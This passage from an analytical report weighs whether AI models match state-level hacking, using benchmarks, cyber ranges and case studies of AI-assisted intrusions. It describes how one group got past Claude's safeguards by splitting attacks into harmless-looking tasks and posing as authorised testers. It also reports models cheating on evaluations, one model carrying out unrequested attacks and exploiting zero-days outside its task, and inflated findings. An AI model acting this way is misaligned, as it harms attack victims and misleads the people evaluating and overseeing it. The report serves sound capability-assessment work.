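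The objection to Microsoft's method is sound, but the tenfold ratio is only the author's rule of thumb, and dividing one rough estimate by another does not produce a reliable count. Microsoft was also among the companies the hackers breached, which gave it some reason to portray them as numerous and highly skilled. A few people could have written the backdoor itself, which had 4,032 lines of rewritten code according to the television segment quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2021). That figure doesn't cover the work inside the victims' networks, which may have taken most of the staff.

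A thousand engineers working for 14 months would amount to about 1,170 person-years, much closer to OC5 than to OC4 on RAND's scale. A hundred engineers would amount to about 117, almost exactly OC4. The evidence about technique slightly favours OC4. In his written *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats* (Kurtz, 2021), the head of the security firm CrowdStrike described the campaign as a combination of methods that adversaries had used for years, while OC5 calls for expertise years ahead of public knowledge. But the committee's vice chairman called it the largest operation of its kind ever detected and noted how carefully the attackers built separate infrastructure for each victim. It is safest to treat SolarWinds as at least OC4 and possibly OC5.

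An AI system that wrote a similar backdoor would have matched only a small part of the operation. To match all of it, the system would also have to break into a software supplier, change the product without anyone noticing, stay hidden for about nine months after release, and pick the most useful victims out of thousands. Even that might not equal the best states can do. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a famous case is likely to be one of the less successful ones.

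### Measuring a whole state

Political scientists have tried for decades to reduce national power to a number. A widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars. It is the mean of a country's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

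A country with 6% of the world total in every category would score 0.06. In 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and runs data centres that draw 5 gigawatts around the clock. It makes no steel and has no soldiers or military budget, so three of its six shares are zero. Its employees are less than a millionth of the world's population. Its electricity use comes to about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.025% of the energy the world uses. Averaging the six shares gives a score of about 0.00004. China's score is more than 5,000 times as high.

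Counting each of Amodei's 50 million AI geniuses as a city resident would raise the company's score only to about 0.003, because the index counts people regardless of their skill. The low score correctly reflects the company's lack of an army and heavy industry, but it is not evidence against the claim that its AI workforce is highly skilled.

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a simpler measure:

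Power = GDP × GDP per head

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Beckley multiplies it by GDP per head because a poor country with a huge population has to spend most of its output keeping its people alive. Nineteenth-century China had an enormous economy and still lost wars to Britain, which had far fewer people but more output to spare.

Using a company's revenue in place of GDP in this formula would overstate the company's output. Revenue is the full price of everything a company sells, while GDP includes only value added, which is sales minus the goods and services bought from others. Suppose the same company has $60 billion in revenue and pays $45 billion of it to other firms, mostly for rented computing. Its value added is $15 billion, and the other $45 billion is part of its suppliers' output.

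| Figures used | Output | People | Output per head | Score, in quadrillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | $60 billion | 5,000 | $12 million | 720 |
| Company value added | $15 billion | 5,000 | $3 million | 45 |
| Value added, counting 50 million AI copies as people | $15 billion | 50 million | $300 | 0.0045 |
| Germany, roughly | $5 trillion | 84 million | $60,000 | 300 |

If revenue is used as the measure of output, the company appears more than twice as powerful as Germany. Using value added instead cuts its score by a factor of 16, because the formula in effect squares output and divides it by population. Even the corrected score makes little sense, since the company could double it by laying off half its staff without reducing output. Counting the AI copies as people lowers the score by another factor of 10,000, and the formula doesn't specify whether to count them. More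 fundamentally, Beckley's measure is about what a government could spare for a contest with its rivals after meeting its people's needs. A company relies on the country around it to meet most of those needs, and it can't tax or conscript anyone.

Both measures work better on the state that controls the AI, because they were made for states. If a government claims that its AI systems are worth another country's workforce, and the claim is true, its output or military strength should eventually grow faster than its rivals'. This test is slow and could miss a secret weapons programme.

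### What developers' thresholds add

AI developers compare their models with their own capability levels, which trigger extra safeguards, and some have said that their models reached one. In OpenAI's framework, a model that can use software tools reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened (strongly defended) critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

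*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of such thresholds as of January 2026. The table condenses several of them and adds the human standard, if any, named in each.

| Developer | What the model must do | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None |
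| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or run novel attacks on hardened targets | None |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Amazon, Critical | Help someone to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | A person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
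| Meta, on zero-days | Find and exploit flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders fix them | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Magic, Critical | Make attacks much cheaper, or help a beginner to break critical infrastructure | Costs for an expert fall tenfold, or a talented undergraduate succeeds with three months and $1 million of computing |

OpenAI's Critical level only partly overlaps with state-level hacking. A model could reach it through zero-day exploits alone, which are only one part of a state's operation, without having the operational capabilities of a HACCA. The SolarWinds hackers reached most of their victims through an update that customers trusted and installed themselves. A model that could repeat that operation would be extremely dangerous, even if it never met the zero-day part of the threshold.

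Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, has the threshold easiest to place on RAND's scale. It refers to an undergraduate with three months and $1 million, who has the time and money of an OC3 team but works alone. Most of the other thresholds include too little detail to place on the scale.

Jackson and colleagues argue more broadly that industry thresholds usually lack a specific threat model, meaning an account of who attacks whom, how, and with what harm. Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave each company free to decide what counts. Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with people working without AI, so each small increase in danger may look acceptable. Meta is a partial exception because it ties each threshold to a described attack. OpenAI's early framework also included a measurable test of whether a model more than doubled an operator's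 productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later dropped that test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

They would prefer thresholds that state probabilities and change as evidence comes in. That would be an improvement if good data existed, but they concede that many of the numbers would have to come from expert opinion, and a precise-looking probability can be as much a guess as the word "significant". The developers wrote their current thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection, and a deliberately cautious trigger may suit that purpose. Outsiders are mistaken if they read "Critical" as a finding that the model matches a state's capability.

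### Limit evals

A standard of comparison is of little use without a test hard enough to show whether an AI meets it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest evaluations of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Everyday tests are much easier, so passing one may show very little, but failing one can be informative if a model would need the same skill to pass the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still fail in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passes, people should act as though it may well have the capability.

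One of his examples is an uplift claim about states, where the worrying capability is AI that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, excluding anything that requires spies or physical access. For the limit eval, testers would recruit people like those who staff a moderately resourced state's hacking programme, give them the AI, and challenge them to carry out attacks as difficult as those the top agencies have managed. The targets would be organisations that had agreed to take part, and the attackers would leave sensitive data alone and explain afterwards how they got in.

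As with any uplift claim, a similar group without the AI would have to attempt the same attacks. For a matching claim, the AI would work without the experts. In either case, the organisation's security staff should not know when the attack will come, or they will be more alert than real defenders. Some abilities would still be hard to test, since hiding for as long as the SolarWinds attackers did would take most of the year.

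Nobody could run a limit eval for the whole-state claim, because it would require a country's worth of AI workers and a rival for them to compete against. Testers can still give AI systems single tasks that once needed a state. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without access to secret information. They produced a design that the laboratory thought credible, but they did not have to obtain any plutonium.

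## What tests of hacking skill show

Published tests of AI hacking are much easier than Karnofsky's limit eval, though they have become harder as models have improved. The simplest are puzzles about a single computer, and the hardest are simulated company networks with security software running. Every kind of test leaves out part of a real operation, so passing one supports claims only about the parts that the test covers.

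| Test | What the AI has to do | What a pass shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Find hidden text in a system with a known weakness | A particular technical skill | Combining skills over a long operation |
| Search of real software | Find flaws that nobody planted | It can find what earlier reviewers missed | Whether an attacker could use the flaws |
| Exploit building | Turn a flaw into access | It can use that kind of flaw | Reaching the target and working inside it |
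| Undefended cyber range | Take over a simulated network | It can carry an attack through many stages | Getting past defences |
| Range with automatic defences | Do the same against hardened machines and security software | It can defeat those protections | People who investigate and respond |
| Range with active defenders | Do the same while a team hunts for it | It can beat that team | Better teams, and staying hidden for months |

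Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected partners, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's figures from a few weeks later were 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That gap is within the margin of error, but both models were well ahead of GPT-5.4, at 52.4%.

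Mythos's score of 73% means that it succeeded in nearly three in four attempts at puzzles that AISI considers expert-level, not that it is better than 73% of experts. Each puzzle also has a solution, while a real intruder can't be sure that a way in exists.

AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is low for this kind of work. The time ratings are partly guesses, because AISI has timed few people on those six tasks.

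In an earlier RAND study, participants had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Using chatbots from August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same challenges, using two models already on public sale. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person running it gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze.

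This is better evidence than most uplift claims have, because the earlier failures provide a comparison. But RAND did not recruit new beginners for the retest, so its conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges is an inference, though a plausible one given how little the instructions contained. The retest also used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent that runs commands itself, so it can't show which change mattered more. At least one model also saved time by building on progress that a different model had left in the target.

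Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tasks may soon be too easy to be informative, and they call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that tests of offence alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

### Finding flaws in real software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a large improvement in both finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the two claims separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found much stronger support for the claim about exploitation.

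Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found that the number exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to partner companies, but Anthropic had also promised those partners and others up to $100 million in credits to spend on its models. A company that searches its code far more thoroughly than before will probably find more flaws even with an older model, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new model's skill at spotting vulnerabilities and how much from the extra money.

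The case of curl suggests that the money mattered. Curl is a widely used library for transferring data, and few pieces of software have had more security checks, reportedly including several by earlier AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI systems were already very good at this work. But curl may have had few flaws left, so even a perfect searcher would have found little. The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic reading of Anthropic's claim, but weaker evidence about how good Mythos is.

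Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, though the model found no new class of flaw. But the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier, however, than finding it in a large body of code.

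Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may well be comparable to an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Those improvements spare people a lot of checking. A fair test of how much better the new model is would give it and an older model the same code and the same budget. When Epoch AI wrote in June, no public benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough for the best models.

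### Building exploits

The evidence on exploits is stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview therefore probably led GPT-5.5, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Some commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were too easy to distinguish the models.

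Even a perfect score on a hacking test can overstate a model's skill. ExploitBench consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the benchmark supplies the flaws, their patches and debugging tools, and combines the results of five attempts at each flaw. Some of the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data.

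OpenAI was also worried about prior exposure, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI found that Astra managed to run code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two tests may be scored differently, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop from 100%. The 39% score is still the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task.

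OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level of its framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. The most striking evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system, which let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine.

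These results mainly support the part of the threshold about zero-day exploits. That part refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. It presumably judged that they would generalise. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how much the experts guided Astra. The designation is reasonable as a precaution, but outsiders can't yet check it from the published evidence.

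The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its own tests, got more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware, each with a goal but no planted flaw. Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Both models faced the same challenges, so this is close to the fair test that Epoch AI lacked for Mythos. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

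Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but its ratings were a poor guide to how often the models solved them. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Only the top level, "Elite", was clearly harder than the others, as neither model solved any of its challenges.

Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the two browser tests differed. Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the exploit Astra built there could not have taken over a normal browser by itself. OpenAI reports an attack that got through the sandbox. The tools, time allowed and expert help may also have differed. Together, the results suggest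 that Astra can sometimes defeat a hardened product but can't be relied on to defeat a particular one. State agencies usually have a particular target in mind, so a claim that a model matches their capability requires evidence of that reliability.

### Cyber ranges

A complete attack combines many of these skills, and according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* it can take an expert weeks or months. AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", tests a small version of such an attack. It simulates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The AI starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

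In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI considered GPT-5.5's performance a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

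Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 6 in 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The jump from 3 to 6 can't establish that the newer version is better, though the success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think so.

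AISI notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive software and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. But the scores probably understate what the models can do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving when the models reached the cap.

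By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had come close to completing the whole range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind on this test. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

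An OC4 operation on RAND's scale takes about 100 person-years, or roughly 200,000 working hours, which is 10,000 times the twenty hours The Last Ones would take a professional. A state doesn't do that work as one continuous chain, and many copies of a model could share it. But finishing The Last Ones shows only that a model can do what a single professional could do in a few days.

### From 32 steps to a campaign

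A simple calculation shows why success on a short attack may not carry over to a long one. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that success on one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single failure ends the attack. If a model finishes 32 steps 60% of the time, its success rate on each step must be:

0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984, or 98.4%

Over 200 steps, the same model would succeed only about 4% of the time:

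0.60^(200/32) ≈ 0.04

The answer is also very sensitive to the starting figure. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the confidence interval for 6 successes in 10.

| Success over 32 steps | Success on each step | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 95.9% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 4% |
| 88% | 99.6% | 45% |

So even if the assumptions held, the results of AISI's ten attempts would fit both a model that almost never completes a 200-step attack and one that completes nearly half of them.

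The assumptions don't hold because steps differ in difficulty, and a model often gets stuck on one hard step after passing many easy ones. The results for Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. If all steps were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps would still finish about one attempt in five, yet Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. That could happen by chance about one time in twelve, but a step that the model couldn't pass is a more natural explanation.

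A failed step doesn't usually end an attack on an undefended network either. The agent can retry the step or look for another route, and it fails only when it runs out of tokens or options. This makes long attacks easier than the calculation implies and helps explain why larger token budgets raise the scores.

Other effects make long attacks harder. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix their own errors. An early mistake can therefore spoil many later steps. When defenders are present, each step also adds to the risk of discovery, and an intruder who has been found may not be able to try again.

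CyScenarioBench tests whole operations of this kind, and scores on it have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular told Epoch AI that these three scores were comparable between developers. Astra scored 59% in September and succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios.

These results have made part of the widely read International AI Safety Report out of date. The report, which independent experts write for governments, concluded in early 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks by themselves. That was still true in April, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. By December it no longer held for simulated networks without a security team, but nobody has shown that it is out of date for networks that people are monitoring.

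### Networks that fight back

Researchers have only begun to test AI attackers against defences that respond. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Some of the networks had security software and honeypots (decoys that reveal intruders). The design also provides for a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

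GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 16.1% of the tasks that required breaking in through a web application and 31.7% of those that required spreading through a network from a first foothold. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%, so much of the difficulty lay in working out where to attack. The systems sometimes adapted their attacks to get past the security software, but they also set off honeypots, left warning signs and did well in one run and badly in the next. Liu and colleagues concluded in June that such systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

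AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with hardened machines, automated security software and no planted route to success. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

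AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that reached the end, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with so few runs, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, so this result is much firmer than the earlier ones on The Last Ones. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

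In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no login details. The range also had one standard Windows protection switched off for technical reasons, lacked recent security updates, and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. This is appropriate in a test of capability, but it means that an ordinary customer could not simply ask for the same attack.

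The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, so the two judgements are compatible. A model that could not break into a defence ministry could still break into many ordinary businesses.

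Cheating makes all these scores harder to interpret. In July AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the answer from a flaw in the test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though it may have shown another, since real hackers also look for shortcuts. Testers therefore need to read the record of a run before they count it as a pass. OpenAI tested for cheating by planting tempting targets around very difficult tasks. Sol went after them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But in September AISI found that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

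The largest remaining gap is the lack of a human opponent. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. According to the NCSC, the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Irregular's separate tests of avoiding detection give some reason to doubt that it could. Astra scored 52% on them and Sol 51%, although Astra was better at almost everything else. The median run also took 15 hours, which would give a watching team most of a day to notice the intruder.

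In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly and to start some runs from outside the network. This would test whether models can break in, a step the setup error let them skip.

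## What real attacks show

Real attacks supply some of what cyber ranges leave out, including victims who never agreed to take part and defenders who might notice. But outsiders usually learn about them from the company whose model the attackers used, and that company picks the cases and keeps the logs. Six questions help in judging any report of an AI-run attack:

1. Who attributes the attack to this group and to AI, and what evidence have they published?
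2. What did people still do?
3. How hard were the targets?
4. Were the methods new?
5. What did the attackers achieve?
6. What could the same people have done without AI?

To assess a matching claim, we mostly need to know what people still did in the attack. An uplift claim depends mostly on what those people could have done without AI, which is the hardest question to answer because nobody carries out the same attack both with and without AI.

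### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations in 2025, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company detected in mid-September and disclosed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

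The operators gave a target to a framework they had built around Claude. The framework divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running authorised tests. The copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they took.

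People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example from the report, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

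These figures allow a rough estimate of how much labour the AI saved. Suppose that each unit of AI work replaced an equal amount of a professional's work. An operator who does only 10–20% of the work personally could then get through five to ten times as much:

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

1 ÷ 0.10 = 10

That would let one operator do the work of up to ten people, the size of an OC3 team on RAND's scale. Matching the 100 people of an OC4 operation would still take 10 to 20 operators. But if the human share of the work fell to 1%, one operator could do the work of 100.

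The estimate probably overstates the AI's contribution. Anthropic based its percentages on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which measure activity better than they measure useful results. Ordinary scanning software has also done some of the repetitive work in intrusions for years. Part of Claude's output was also worthless. It frequently overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

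Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. It is hard to tell whether this is a poor result, because nobody has published how often state teams succeed against similar targets. Anthropic also banned the accounts over the ten days after it detected them, which may have stopped attacks that would have worked. The successful intrusions included high-value targets. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so people may have done much of the spying that followed.

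The group used ordinary methods, relying overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers use and writing code mostly to connect Claude to them. Anthropic wrote that this gave the attackers an "operational scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns". But according to Anthropic, the attackers already worked for a state, so the case can't show that AI raised anyone to a state's level. It is better evidence that AI can save a state's hackers a lot of labour.

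Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had given them nothing to check. The report contains no technical indicators, such as server addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It names no victims and doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to China. Some researchers also doubted that attackers could get so much out of a model that often refused or failed when the researchers tried similar work.

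Defenders of the report can reasonably reply that victims often want confidentiality, and that Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Publishing indicators might not have helped much, since the signature of a freely available tool would also flag legitimate testers. Anthropic also disclosed the invented findings and the small number of successes, which it could have left out if it wanted to exaggerate. These points make the account more believable, but accepting the attribution still requires trusting Anthropic. In September 2026 the company called the campaign's sponsor only "suspected", which may be a retreat or just looser wording. Its newer report does include indicators for several cases.

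### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The newer report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these cases are the most notable it found, not typical ones. The 832 banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) give a better idea of ordinary misuse. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of those accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. Most of the banned users therefore seem to have wanted help with programming more than an AI that could hack autonomously.

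The September report's main hacking cases were much more ambitious.

| Group | Who they were | Targets | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Technology companies, an airline and an energy company, among others | More than a terabyte from one company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
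| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim and an AI vendor's access keys, but not the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
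| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 political, media and related organisations | Internal access to at least 14, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |

Individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and some break-ins took two or three hours. In one ShinyHunters operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. People still made the main decisions, including how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily worse.

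The attackers also tried to limit invented findings. GTG-50020's system retested any access its agents reported. GTG-10007 told its agents to provide evidence, and the French activist's agents vetted findings from several AI models. Anthropic doesn't report how well these checks worked, but they suggest that the obstacle it described in November 2025 came partly from how the attackers organised the work.

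Most of these groups were already skilled before they used AI. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group that American officials blame for SolarWinds. That group had already reached a state's level without AI. AI made it faster, because its AI agents watched for security products that recognised its malware and then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. One of its suspected affiliates exposed the address of their own server and several access tokens, a kind of mistake that well-run intelligence services try to train their staff to avoid.

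The undergraduates in GTG-10007 also had relevant backgrounds. They studied in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group is therefore better evidence that AI helps capable students than that it turns ordinary students into state-level hackers.

The French activist's campaign is the strongest evidence for uplift. Working alone, this person broke into at least a third of the 42 targets and built a search engine, loaded with tens of millions of records, for exposing people affiliated with a political movement. A lone hacker would rank as OC2 on RAND's scale, but this output looks closer to an OC3 team's. However, Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the activist was beforehand, and the targets were probably easier to breach than GTG-1002's, since party websites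 and media outlets rarely have the defences of a major technology company.

Some of the attackers found new flaws, even though Anthropic says no operation "depended on some entirely novel technique." The techniques were familiar, but the attackers could apply them to flaws that nobody had fixed. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. These discoveries are the closest that Anthropic's report comes to showing the rarer abilities of a state, but finding a flaw in website software is much easier than building a reliable attack on a hardened phone.

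The attackers in all five cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos or Fable models. The cases may therefore understate what attackers could do with the best AI. The cases also leave out attackers Anthropic failed to catch and those who used another company's models.

### Google's reports

Google has evidence from beyond its own models because its Threat Intelligence Group also draws on break-ins that its security firm Mandiant investigates. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

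The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw, mainly because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google also argued that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at noticing and ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit.

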